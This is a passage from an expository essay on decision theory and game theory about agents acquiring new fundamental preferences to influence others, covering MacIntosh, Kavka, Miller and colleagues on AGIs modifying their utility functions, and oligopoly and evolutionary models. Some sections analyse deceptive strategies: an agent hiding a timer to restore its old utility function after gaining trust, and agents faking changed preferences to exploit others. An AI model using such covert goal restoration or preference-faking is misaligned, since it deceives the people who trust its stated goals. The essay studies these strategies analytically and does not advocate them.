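A rule of thumb is therefore usually better than a new utility function. But someone who uses a rule of thumb has to keep checking for exceptions, which takes time. Suppose a player who checks for exceptions wins 60 games out of 100. If she stopped checking, she would miss the winning sacrifice in 3 of those games, but she would win 5 others with the time she saved, for a total of 62. If she can't stop checking as long as winning is all she wants, her present wish to win gives her a reason to become a player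 who values pieces for their own sake. An agent that could calculate instantly, or could decide not to check, would have no such reason.

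## Adopting new preferences to influence other agents

People often respond to what an agent wants before the agent acts on it. A landlord prefers a tenant who would be ashamed to miss the rent, and a bully picks on children who hate fighting. The argument for goal preservation doesn't cover such cases. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh concluded that an agent that maximises expected utility should sometimes acquire new fundamental preferences because of how others will respond to them. He argued for this in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) and more fully in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992).

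### The deterrence dilemma

Suppose you lead a nuclear power and want to minimize harm to everyone, including the citizens of a rival power. The rival can correctly predict whether you would retaliate against an attack, and it will attack unless you would. But once it had attacked, retaliating would kill many more people and protect nobody. You would therefore hold back, so the rival attacks. MacIntosh calls this the deterrence dilemma. As in the promise game, the agent suffers because somebody correctly predicts its later choice, but here it needs a credible threat instead of a credible promise.

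*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that can't rely on bluffing because its rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. A nation that could bluff successfully, or had a machine that would retaliate automatically, wouldn't face the dilemma.

Without such alternatives, it seems rational to intend to retaliate, since this prevents the attack, but irrational to actually retaliate. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliating is rational too, because forming the intention was rational. MacIntosh wanted to reach the same conclusion while keeping the standard principle that a rational choice maximises expected utility by the preferences the agent has when it chooses.

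His solution is that you should come to prefer retaliating. Suppose an attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation does another 50. If you keep your present preferences, the rival is certain to attack and you will hold back, so the total harm is 50. If you come to prefer retaliating after an attack, the chance of an attack falls to 1%, and the expected harm is 0.01 · 100 = 1. Your present preferences therefore recommend acquiring the new one. If the rival attacks anyway, retaliating maximises expected utility by your new preferences, so you never choose against the preferences you have at the time.

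A preference for retaliation doubles the harm of any attack that does happen, from 50 to 100. If the chance of an attack is r without the preference and q with it, the expected harm is 50r without it and 100q with it. Acquiring the preference is therefore worthwhile only if it more than halves the chance of an attack.

### Wanting something because wanting it pays

MacIntosh distinguishes an instrumental preference from an instrumental reason for having a preference. A student who wants good grades only to get into graduate school has an instrumental preference, and would stop caring about grades if the school began to admit everyone. You have an instrumental reason for wanting to retaliate, because wanting to retaliate prevents the attack. Retaliation itself prevents nothing, so MacIntosh argues that you do not want it only as a means to peace.

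An instrumental preference for retaliation wouldn't deter the rival, because it would vanish as soon as an attack had made retaliation useless. You have to want to retaliate for its own sake. That makes your preference fundamental, unlike the student's derived preference for good grades, even though you acquired it for the sake of something else. The retired woman who took up gardening in order to care about something again also ended up with a fundamental preference that she had acquired for a reason.

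According to MacIntosh, philosophers have traditionally recognised three reasons for preferring something: it is objectively valuable, it has a feature one already likes, or it would bring about something one already wants. He adds a fourth reason, that *preferring* it would bring about something one already wants.

MacIntosh gives a more peaceful example in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993). You have no marbles and want as many as possible. Your neighbour has plenty but is tired of guarding them against you, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five. You currently prefer five marbles to none, so you should come to want exactly five. MacIntosh generalises that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to bring about what the first set favours.

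The VNM axioms contain no such test, but a VNM-rational agent doesn't need one to accept the neighbour's offer. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, like any other option, and finds it worth five marbles. MacIntosh's conclusion therefore follows from ordinary expected utility theory. This doesn't settle whether the agent can make such a change, or whether others will respond as it hopes.

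### A visible penalty in the promise game

Suppose the agent in the promise game can add a penalty c to its utility function, so that it values leaving Alice unrewarded after she has played Nice at 3 − c instead of 3. The penalty changes how the agent ranks the same outcomes, and the agent doesn't pay a fine to anyone.

The agent still withholds the reward if the penalty c is less than 1, is indifferent if c is exactly 1, and gives the reward if c is greater than 1. With c = 1.5, for example, withholding the reward is worth 1.5 and giving it is worth 2. If Alice sees the penalty before she moves, she plays Nice, and the result is worth 2 instead of 0 by the agent's old utility function.

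The table gives the results by the old function for three possible Alices.

| Alice | Agent keeps its function | Agent adds the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Nice only if she sees the penalty | 0 | 2 |
| Plays Mean in any case | 0 | 0 |
| Plays Nice in any case | 3 | 2 |

If Alice can't see the agent's utility function, her move can't depend on the penalty, so only the last two rows are possible. The agent gains nothing by changing, and it loses 1 if she would have played Nice anyway. More generally, if the agent assigns probability a to the first row and b to the last, adding the penalty changes its expected utility by 2a − b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, for instance, its expected utility would fall by 0.1, so it should keep its old function.

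A penalty of 100 would have the same effect on Alice as one of 1.5, but it might distort other decisions, for example if the agent could later save a life by spending the reward on medicine. MacIntosh recommends changing preferences only where the situation requires it, because an agent's existing preferences usually serve their own ends well. In the deterrence dilemma, the agent should keep hating harm in general but make an exception for retaliation.

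Promises and threats differ in when the new preference makes the agent act against its old utility function. After a successful promise, the agent always has to give the reward, which lowers its utility by 1 under the old function. A successful threat prevents the attack, so the agent has to retaliate only if deterrence fails, but retaliating may then kill millions of people.

### If deterrence fails

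MacIntosh argues that even if the rival attacks, you have no reason to drop your wish to retaliate. You acquired the wish in order to keep harm low, and after an attack it can only increase harm. But you no longer want as little harm as possible in all circumstances. You now want it except after an attack, so by your new ranking it would be a mistake to turn back into someone who holds back. The argument for goal preservation supports him here, because it applies again once nobody is left to influence.

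MacIntosh argues that adopting the preference to retaliate is unlike handing the decision to a machine, because you acquire the preference willingly and will act on it willingly. On his proposal, your whole ranking changes, so retaliating violates none of your remaining preferences. Merely adding a wish to retaliate to an unchanged wish to avoid harm would leave you with an incoherent ranking.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a similar proposal in a footnote to *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). To give yourself an intention to retaliate, he wrote, you would have to give yourself a desire that would move you to carry it out. Retaliating would then serve that desire, but if the desire didn't cohere with your others, Lewis thought retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it wouldn't serve your desires as a whole. This seems right about most people, since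 somebody who hates bloodshed still hates it after working himself into a rage. But it doesn't apply to a VNM-rational agent that has replaced its utility function, because the new function already weighs everything the agent now cares about.

MacIntosh gives more attention to a third objection. You might learn after the attack that nothing could have deterred the rival, perhaps because it had programmed its missiles years earlier to launch. Your preference for retaliating then never served a purpose, but you still have it and will act on it. MacIntosh answers that you should have acquired a more selective preference, for retaliating only against attackers whom your readiness to retaliate might have deterred. The attack doesn't by itself prove that the rival could not have been deterred, since deterrence only makes an attack less likely.

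The same refinement would help in the promise game. The agent could apply the penalty only if Alice would otherwise have played Mean. If it could find out afterwards which Alice it had faced, it would no longer lose 1 to the Alice who plays Nice anyway.

However, sparing undeterrable attackers gives a rival who wants to attack a reason to become undeterrable first, for example by putting its missiles on a timer that nobody can stop. Similarly, if Alice would have played Nice anyway, she has a reason to hide it. MacIntosh avoids this problem by stipulating that the enemy can't choose whether it is deterrable. If opponents can choose, the less selective preference may deter better, but an agent with that preference will sometimes retaliate against attackers it could not have deterred.

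### Marbles for people who hate marbles

MacIntosh accepts some uncomfortable consequences of his argument. Suppose your neighbour instead offers you five marbles on condition that you come to hate marbles. If you accept, he will force them on you, and you will wish he hadn't. MacIntosh thinks you should accept, because you now want marbles, and five are more than none. Your later self's frustration is a reason to refuse only if you care about it now.

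He defends this by arguing that nobody can always take their future preferences into account. If you now prefer films to a house and will later prefer the house, choosing by both preferences would mean preferring each to the other, and nobody can maximise using such a ranking. But the argument works only if future preferences must count exactly as present ones do. Pettigrew's weighted average of present and future utilities gives a coherent ranking, provided the two selves' utilities can be put on a common scale.

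MacIntosh argues that you can satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, even though you will no longer have it when you get what it was for. His example is life insurance, which people buy so that their families will have money after their death, when they themselves will no longer have any preferences.

### Corruption and cohesion of reasons

More than ten years before MacIntosh, Kavka had considered changing one's preferences to deter an attack, and he was much less comfortable with the idea. He thinks a leader may be morally right to form the intention to retaliate, but that a fully rational and moral leader can't form it, because she sees conclusive reasons against carrying it out. She would have to start some process that might change her values, such as a programme of re-education, because simply vowing to retaliate wouldn't be enough. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student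 who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

On this view, the leader in effect delegates the retaliation to her future self, as she might delegate it to a vengeful general or a machine. Kavka calls the process self-corruption and argues that it could be her duty. He imagines one leader who refuses to corrupt herself and lets the disaster happen, a second who succeeds in corrupting herself, and a third who sincerely tries but fails. He suspects that we admire the third most, although she is the only one who fails at what she set out to do.

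MacIntosh objects to the word "corruption". He asks by what standard the leader has become worse, since her original preferences recommend the change and her later actions follow from her new preferences. Kavka thinks that killing millions of innocent people for no purpose is wrong whatever the killer prefers. That gives him a standard, but it is a moral one that doesn't come from expected utility theory. He and MacIntosh can still agree that retaliating is worse than holding back according to the leader's old utility function and better according to her new one.

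Lewis sides with Kavka. He thinks it is right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it, and sees no contradiction because these are different acts on different days. He also doubts that anyone has ever faced the dilemma. A commander whose country had just suffered a nuclear attack wouldn't know how much of it was left, or whether a counterattack might still save some of it. Lewis thinks that intending to counterattack only where it might do some good would be enough to deter any rival. If so, no leader needs to adopt a preference for useless vengeance. MacIntosh's argument is about agents with no easier way to influence others, and Lewis gives a reason to think that such agents are rare.

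Kavka, who refereed MacIntosh's 1992 paper, raised a more general worry. If the only justification for a preference is that having it served an earlier preference, and the same is true of the earlier one, why should it matter whether we satisfy any of them? MacIntosh answers that an agent's first preferences need no justification. She may have been born with them, and having a fundamental preference for something just means that it matters to her. The VNM axioms don't require preferences to be justified either.

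### The toxin puzzle

An agent that would benefit from a new preference may still be unable to acquire it. Kavka devised a puzzle about this, which MacIntosh discusses at length. Someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for a while, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. By tomorrow you will already have been paid or not, so drinking it will only make you sick. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink it.

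Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the sickness −5. If you came to prefer drinking the toxin, you would get the money and then drink, for a total of 95 by your present utility function. If you can't adopt this preference, you get 0. MacIntosh concludes that you should adopt it. The preference need only cover this particular nausea, which comes with a reward for having intended it.

He also thinks an ideally rational agent would acquire this preference directly, just by seeing its advantages. When you look out of the window and see rain, you don't have to arrange to believe that it is raining, and your beliefs about umbrellas and picnics change too. MacIntosh sees no reason why preferences should be different. Nausea will still be unpleasant, but he points out that people can prefer unpleasant things. A martyr, for example, may think it nobler to help others by suffering than by easier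 means. A person who can't change this way has an excuse, but is less than ideally rational. Knowing her limits, she shouldn't sign a contract for a house she plans to buy with the million.

The comparison with belief is the weakest part of MacIntosh's case. Seeing rain gives you evidence for what you come to believe, that it is raining. The million dollars gives you a reason to *want* to prefer drinking the toxin, but it doesn't make the toxin any more worth drinking. MacIntosh raises this objection himself and replies that, in situations like this one, the value of preferring something is a reason to prefer it. This reply comes close to assuming what he needed to show.

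He has a fallback that achieves most of the same result. If you can't change your preferences directly, you may be able to arrange for them to change through hypnosis, conditioning or a pill, and subtract any disadvantage of doing so from the value of the offer. If you subtract 10 for hypnosis, the offer is still worth 85. Expected utility theory ranks the acts available to an agent, but it doesn't determine whether "come to prefer the toxin" is one of them. That depends on how the agent works. It probably isn't available to most people, but it may be to a program that can edit its own utility function.

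By your present utility function, though, you would do better still, getting 100 instead of 95, if you preferred drinking the toxin only until you had the money. You may not be able to *intend* to drink it if you know you will have changed your mind by morning. But in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, MacIntosh describes a version in which you only have to *want*, by tonight, to drink it tomorrow, and a pill that wore off at dawn would be enough. Anyone who pays for a change of preferences, or trusts an agent because of one, therefore has to ask how long the change will last.

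### What other agents can see

Omohundro allowed for changes of this kind when he listed exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and reveal it to an opponent, who might then not dare to attack. He noted that the opponent would have to believe it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the idea for artificial agents. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which such an agent would want to change its utility function:

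- By its old utility function, it expects to do better if it changes.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition is the usual rule that an agent chooses by its current utility function, and Miller and colleagues think it is probably necessary and sufficient by itself. The other two conditions describe when the first is likely to hold. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it wouldn't need to please anyone, so it would have no reason to change its preferences to influence others. Miller and colleagues also allow for exceptions, such as an agent that values the change for its own sake.

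Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can hold because the change itself can be part of the best behaviour, so an agent can't always do as well by keeping its old function and behaving as a changed agent does. For example, if a gunman with a brain scanner will shoot you unless you change what you want, acting as if you had changed won't help. Alice has no brain scanner, but she too responds to what the agent wants, and she moves before it has a chance to behave well.

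Making oneself visibly honest isn't always an advantage. In one of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose the defender loses 0, 10 and 3 in these cases, respectively. A defender that visibly can't lie will say its castle is strong whenever that's true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the defender loses 5 on average. If everyone knows the defender might lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, so the defender loses only 3.

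Specifying the right change can also be hard. An agent might want to deter blackmail by making itself hate giving in. But it would have to distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95, or it could never buy anything.

### Being known to be able to change again

An agent that can change its utility function once can perhaps do it again, and other agents will take this into account. Miller and colleagues point out that this ability weakens the agent's reputation. People usually trust a merchant who has always kept her word partly because she would lose future business by breaking it. An agent that could win back everyone's trust by rewriting itself would lose less by breaking a promise, so its good record is weaker evidence that it will keep the next one.

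An agent may even have to change its preferences to keep the trust it already had. Suppose that before a first date or a business negotiation, anyone could cast a spell on themselves that visibly forced them to tell the truth. People would start to distrust anyone who didn't cast it. An agent can therefore be worse off for being able to make itself honest, even if it never does so.

In the promise game, the changed agent wouldn't choose to change back before rewarding Alice, because it now prefers to reward her. But before the change, the agent might have hidden a timer in its program, set to restore the old function as soon as she has played Nice. By the old function, this would be worth 3 instead of 2, so an agent that could hide a timer would want to. Alice plays Nice only if she thinks the chance of a timer is below 1/2. If she knows that the agent could have hidden one without her noticing,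 she should expect it and play Mean. So Alice needs to see the agent's present utility function and also be confident that nothing will replace it before she gets her reward.

The changed agent also has reason to fear timers. Miller and colleagues predict that such agents will spend resources searching for anything their earlier selves may have planted to change them back. The resources spent, and the suspicion that remains, make changing preferences less worthwhile.

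A series of changes can also lead to a very bad outcome by the agent's original utility function, even if the agent welcomes each change. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance and adopt a shared utility function that weights both products equally. A more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by including, in its first change, a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function. Whether its allies would accept such a clause depends on what it permits. They have reason to trust the agent less if the clause makes its new preferences easier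 to undo.

### Competition and convergence

Miller and colleagues then consider a population of such agents in a "hyper-competitive" environment, where many agents compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind means death, everyone has the same technology, and the agents don't cooperate to reduce the competition. Each agent gives a share p of the weight in its utility function to being a good ally, a frightening enemy and so on, and the rest to its original goals. If a higher p always brings in more resources, agents that keep p low will lose out to those that raise it, so competition pushes p towards 1. An agent that began as a paperclip maker might end up caring only a little about paperclips. This could still be the best choice by its original utility function, because the agent can't make any paperclips if it dies.

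This conclusion follows from the assumptions but depends heavily on them. Miller and colleagues stipulate that resources increase with p rather than deriving this from a model of how the agents interact. Their own castle example shows that making an agent more trustworthy can also make it easier to exploit. They also leave open whether the agents might agree to limit p, as competing firms sometimes agree to limit advertising.

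They are more tentative about whether all the agents would end up with nearly the same utility function, which they call "merely a possibility". They sounded more confident in a preprint from earlier that year, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), where they wrote that agents in such an environment *will* abandon almost all of their original functions. The published version adds "under certain plausible conditions". Convergence would need a single function that is best for surviving everywhere, but they suggest that different functions might work best in different places. They add that agents with shared goals would find it easier to cooperate, which would weaken the competition that was supposed to make them alike.

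The best utility function may also depend on which functions the other agents have. Suppose agents can be aggressive or passive. An aggressive agent gets its way against a passive one, but two aggressive agents ruin each other by fighting. An agent therefore does better by becoming aggressive when the others are passive, and passive when they are aggressive. The population would settle into a mixture of the two, so competition would keep the agents' utility functions different.

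## When different preferences pay: results from game theory

Economists have found that, if others can see an agent's preferences, having different ones benefits the agent in a large class of ordinary situations, not only in odd cases like the gunman with a brain scanner. Their early examples came from business, where an owner can put someone with different aims in charge.

### Managers who want to sell too much

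In 1985, the economist John Vickers showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about output. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) studied what happens when competing owners all choose their managers' aims this way. In their model, the owners write contracts, and then the managers compete, each knowing the other's contract.

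Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price falls as they make more of it. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is

q₁ · (12 − q₁ − q₂)

The managers choose their outputs at the same time. If the second firm makes q₂ units, the first firm's profit is highest when it makes (12 − q₂)/2 units, and the second firm's best output depends on the first's in the same way. If both managers maximise profit, each firm therefore makes 4 units, the price is 4 above cost, and each firm earns 16.

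Now the first owner pays his manager as if every unit earned an extra 3, and lets the rival see the contract. The manager maximises q₁ · (15 − q₁ − q₂), so he makes (15 − q₂)/2 units. Each manager's output is the best response to the other's when the first makes 6 units and the second makes 3. The price is only 3 above cost, but the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The bonus doesn't have to reduce the owner's income, because the owner can lower the manager's fixed salary until his total pay is just enough to keep him.

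The owner couldn't have achieved this just by announcing that its firm would make 6 units. The rival knows that if it made 3, a manager who maximised profit would make 4.5. The bonus makes the announcement believable, as the visible penalty makes the promise to Alice believable.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward managers for sales revenue rather than output, which has the same effect here. A manager who gets credit for revenue gives less weight to costs. If a unit costs 10 and the contract puts 70% of the weight on profit and 30% on revenue, the manager behaves as though a unit cost 7.

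The second owner can also offer a bonus. If one owner's bonus is t, the other's most profitable bonus is 3 − t/4. So if the first owner offers 3, the second does best by offering 2.25, which raises its profit from 9 to about 10.1. The first owner then wants to change its bonus too, and the adjustments end only when both bonuses are 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. The table shows an owner's profit with and without such a bonus.

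| | Other owner gives no bonus | Other owner gives 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 16 | 10.24 |
| Bonus of 2.4 | 17.92 | 11.52 |

Offering the bonus raises an owner's profit whatever the other owner does, but when both offer it, both earn less than if neither had. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, like Hedden's leftist and his older self.

### Competing on price

Both owners can gain from managers who don't maximise profit if their firms compete on price instead of quantity. Suppose the firms sell somewhat different products, and each sells 33 units minus its own margin (price minus cost) plus half its rival's margin. Managers who maximise profit each choose a margin of 22, sell 22 units and earn 484 for their firm. An owner does better with a manager who is reluctant to sell. If both owners reward their managers as if every unit earned 3 less than it does, the managers each raise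 their margin to 24, sell 21 units and earn 504.

The difference lies in how a rival responds. When one firm expands its output, the other cuts back, so each owner wants an aggressive manager. When one firm raises its price, the other raises its own too, so each owner wants a restrained manager. Sklivas (1987) also found that firms behave more competitively if they choose quantities and more like a cartel if they choose prices.

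An owner that makes its manager reluctant to sell raises its rival's profit even more than its own. If only one owner subtracts 3 per unit sold, its profit rises from 484 to about 486, while its rival's rises to about 502.

Fershtman and Judd found that these distortions depend on the number of competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants a manager who maximises profit. With very many firms, each owner wants a manager who nearly maximises profit. If n firms compete on quantity in the first example, no owner wants to change their bonus when all of them set it at 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). This is 2.4 for two firms, about 1.07 for ten and about 0.12 for a hundred.

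Owners could also write contracts that fix output. If one owner orders its manager to make 4 units whatever happens, the other owner can't influence that manager by offering its own manager a bonus, and can do no better than make 4 units too. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners usually write contracts before they know what demand will be. They therefore want managers who can respond to the market, and such managers can also respond to the bonus a rival owner offers its manager.

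### A theorem about almost every game

These examples might owe their results to convenient formulas. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that they don't. Suppose player 1 chooses action x₁ and player 2 chooses x₂. Player 1's true payoff is Π(x₁, x₂), but it chooses as if its payoff were

U = Π(x₁, x₂) + B(x₁, x₂, τ)

Here B is a distortion, and the number τ gives its direction and size. When τ is 0, there is no distortion. For example, if B is τ times the other player's payoff, Player 1 is altruistic when τ is positive and spiteful when it is negative. In the duopoly, B is τ · q₁, and τ is the bonus.

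The theorem assumes that players can vary their actions by arbitrarily small amounts in any direction, and that payoffs and distortions are smooth functions of those actions. It covers equilibria in which neither player randomises and each player's action maximises its own distorted payoff, given the other's action. In the main version, the players also know each other's distorted payoffs. Under these assumptions, if player 2 has no distortion, then for almost every combination of payoffs and type of distortion, player 1 gets a higher true payoff with some nonzero τ than with none. "Almost every" means roughly that a combination picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

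The proof separates two effects of a small distortion. Writing dx₁/dτ and dx₂/dτ for how fast the two actions change as τ moves away from 0, player 1's true payoff changes at the rate

(∂Π/∂x₁) · (dx₁/dτ) + (∂Π/∂x₂) · (dx₂/dτ)

The first term is zero because an undistorted player already chooses the action that maximises Π, and near a smooth maximum, a small change in action barely changes Π. The second term depends on whether player 2's action matters to player 1, and whether player 2 reacts. It is nonzero for almost every combination, so a small distortion in one direction or the other helps.

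The table shows how the two effects grow in the duopoly. The direct loss is what the first firm would lose if its rival kept making 4 units, and the indirect gain is what the first firm gains from the rival's cut in output.

| Visible bonus | Outputs | Direct loss | Indirect gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.02 and 3.99 | 0.0004 | 0.0402 | 16.04 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 and 3.9 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 16.38 |
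| 3 | 6 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 8 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Cutting the bonus from 0.3 to 0.03 divides the loss by 100 but the gain by only about 10. At a bonus of 6, the loss equals the gain, and any larger bonus leaves the owner worse off than no bonus at all.

The theorem is weaker than "almost every game" may suggest. It shows that some distortion of a player's preferences helps her, but the opposite distortion usually does harm, so a player who gains from a little altruism would usually lose from a little spite. Also, the games that agents actually play aren't a random sample of games with smooth payoff functions. A shopper choosing between two brands of tea, for example, has only two options, and neither brand will change because of her tastes.

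The promise game isn't covered either, because Alice and the agent each choose between two actions, and a very small penalty changes nobody's behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues note that such games need a different analysis, covering large changes as well as small ones, although the results may be similar.

### Preferences that spread because they pay

Most of this research is about evolution. In the usual model, people choose according to their own preferences, but their true payoffs determine how common those preferences become. Successful people might have more children who inherit their preferences, or more imitators. Heifetz and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, a population that starts with every degree of a distortion almost never loses it entirely. If everyone else maximised their true payoffs, someone with a little of the right distortion would do better than them,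 and her preferences would spread.

In a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), they work out which distortion survives in several games. One is the quantity duopoly, except that a unit made by one firm lowers the other's price by b instead of 1. They prove that the population settles on a distortion of

12b² / (4 + 2b − b²)

as long as b is strictly between −1 and 1. As b approaches 1, this approaches 2.4, the same as the bonuses chosen by the two owners. Selection therefore also leads to profits near 11.52, although everyone would earn about 16 if nobody had the distortion.

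Heifetz and colleagues interpret this distortion as overconfidence. A manager who mistakenly believes that every unit will sell for 3 more than it really will makes the same choices as one with a bonus of 3 per unit. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell whether the manager had a false belief or a different aim, which is the identification problem again.

A negative b means the players help each other, as partners in a joint project might. If b is −1/2, the surviving distortion is about 1.09, so overconfidence is still an advantage, now because it encourages the partner to work harder. The average payoff rises from 64 to about 66.6.

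In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied games with finitely many actions and allowed every possible preference over the results. They found that if people can see each other's preferences, a stable population must reach an efficient result. For example, if everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a newcomer who is indifferent between all results can defect against the defectors but cooperate with newcomers like herself, since she can recognise them. She does as well as the defectors when she meets them and better when she meets her own kind. The population in the duopoly can't reach an efficient result this way, because its members differ only in how much they value output and none of them can favour its own kind.

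### When others can't see the preferences

All these benefits come from influencing others, so they disappear if nobody can detect the distortion. If the rival expects a profit-maximising manager and makes 4 units, a manager with a secret bonus of 3 makes 5.5, and the firm earns 5.5 · 2.5 = 13.75 instead of 16. In 2001, Ely and Yilankaya, and separately Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, showed in evolutionary models that maximising true payoffs is stable if preferences are completely hidden.

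Most real cases lie between full visibility and secrecy. Suppose the rival sees the contract with probability p and otherwise assumes there is no bonus. The manager doesn't know whether the rival has seen it.

| Chance that the rival sees the contract | Most profitable bonus | Expected profit with that bonus | Expected profit with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 13.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 16.01 | 14.06 |
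| 0.5 | 1.17 | 16.33 | 15.51 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

Any chance p that others will see the bonus makes some bonus worthwhile, but the benefit shrinks quickly as p falls. The owner can gain at most p²/(1 − p/2), which is about 0.01 when p is 10%. At that chance, offering a bonus of 3 would lose the owner nearly 2. If changing an agent's preferences costs anything, a small chance that others will notice isn't a good enough reason to do it.

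Heifetz and colleagues couldn't extend their general theorem to imperfect observation, because such games often have many equilibria close together, and a distortion may help in one and hurt in another. But they proved that the distortion survives in one version of the duopoly where each player receives a noisy signal of the other's distortion. Their proof relies on the noise being bounded, so that players can sometimes be certain that a distortion isn't zero. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya assumed instead that people see each other's preferences with a fixed probability. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extended this approach to games between separate populations, such as buyers and sellers.

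Opponents don't always need to observe an agent's preferences directly, for example by reading a contract or scanning a brain. In the duopoly studied by Heifetz and colleagues, players who repeatedly choose the best response to the other's last action end up at the same equilibrium as players who know each other's distortions. If a firm keeps flooding the market, its rival will learn to expect it. But this takes time, and the firm could achieve the same thing without changing its preferences, by flooding the market as a deliberate strategy.

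The rival must also expect the bonus to stay in place. Suppose the rival has seen the bonus of 3 and made its 3 units. If the first owner could secretly cancel the bonus before its manager chose how much to make, the manager would make 4.5 units and earn 20.25, which is better than 18. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back, and both firms return to making 4 units. The owner has the same temptation as an agent who could hide a timer from Alice. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms rarely alter their contracts, which makes sense if rewriting them is slow or public.

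### When some can fake their preferences

Deception makes the gains less secure, because the preferences that others reward are the ones most worth faking. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models preferences that evolve together with the ability to hide them. Each person has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Sophistication itself reduces fitness, but in some encounters it lets people deceive less sophisticated opponents about what they want and intend. In all other encounters, both people see each other's preferences.

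Heller and Mohlin found that, with minor exceptions, an outcome in which everyone takes the same definite action is stable only if it is efficient and a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, meaning that nobody could get a higher true payoff by changing only their own action. Everyone in such a population has the same ability to deceive.

No outcome of the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. If everyone defects, people who recognise each other as cooperators can do better together. But if everyone cooperates, someone who passes for a cooperator and then defects does better than the rest. Heller and Mohlin also found populations in which good and bad deceivers coexist and people act in several ways. Some of the behaviour in these populations isn't a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, so deception doesn't always return everyone to maximising those payoffs.

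In the promise game, Nice followed by the reward isn't an equilibrium under the original payoffs either, because the agent would rather keep the reward. Heller and Mohlin's result doesn't apply directly to a game with two roles and two moves, but the same pressure exists there. The more often Alice meets agents that have really changed, the more she will trust, and the more an agent that only appears to have changed can take from her.

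### From managers to an agent that changes itself

In the delegation models, nobody's utility function has to change. The owner wants profit throughout. The manager may want only money. If so, his preference for output is derived from his preference for pay, and he would lose his preference for output if the bonus ended. Fershtman and Judd mention that an owner could instead hire someone with a known inclination, such as a manager who likes to advertise aggressively. That manager's preference might well be fundamental, but he had it before he was hired.

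In the evolutionary models, too, individuals keep the preferences they have, and only the proportions in the population change. An overconfident trader may not care about true payoffs, as the model defines them, even if her type has spread. So the spread of overconfidence gives a realistic trader no reason to adopt it, unless it would also get her more of what she wants. These models help explain why agents have the preferences they do, but they don't show that any agent would choose to acquire them.

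The theorem's result about a single player's benefit does apply to an agent that can change its own preferences. Let Π be the agent's present utility function. If others can see the change and the game meets the theorem's conditions, there is almost always a distorted utility function that leads to a better result as measured by Π. MacIntosh's advice to acquire useful preferences would therefore apply to far more than nuclear deterrence and marbles, as long as the agent can make the change easily and keep it visible.

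However, an owner can judge every new contract by the same standard, while an agent that changes its own preferences also changes the standard by which it judges later changes. Suppose the first firm is a single agent that originally wants only profit, its rival never changes, and each can see what the other wants. The agent gives itself a taste for output worth 3 per unit, and its profit rises from 16 to 18. The same theorem now applies to its new function, by which a further visible change would be an improvement because the rival would cut its output even more.

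| Taste for output, per unit | Agent's output | Rival's output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows the best available change, judged by the function in the row above. With a taste of 3, the agent values its situation at 6 · (3 + 3) = 36. Changing its taste to 7.5 raises this value to 9 · (1.5 + 3) = 40.5, although its profit falls to 13.5. After one more change, it makes 12 units, drives its rival out of the market and earns no profit. It then has no reason to change again, because even a monopolist could not do better by its latest function.

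An owner would have stopped at 3. An agent that foresees the whole sequence would refuse the first change, unless it could make that change the last one. Miller and colleagues suggested that an agent's first change could include an aversion to later changes, to protect it from powerful rivals. In this example, the agent needs that aversion to protect it from its own next improvement.

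## Trade and contracts that leave utility functions unchanged

In the delegation models, the owners benefit from a taste for output without acquiring it themselves. Agents can often serve others' aims without adopting them, and the simplest way is trade.

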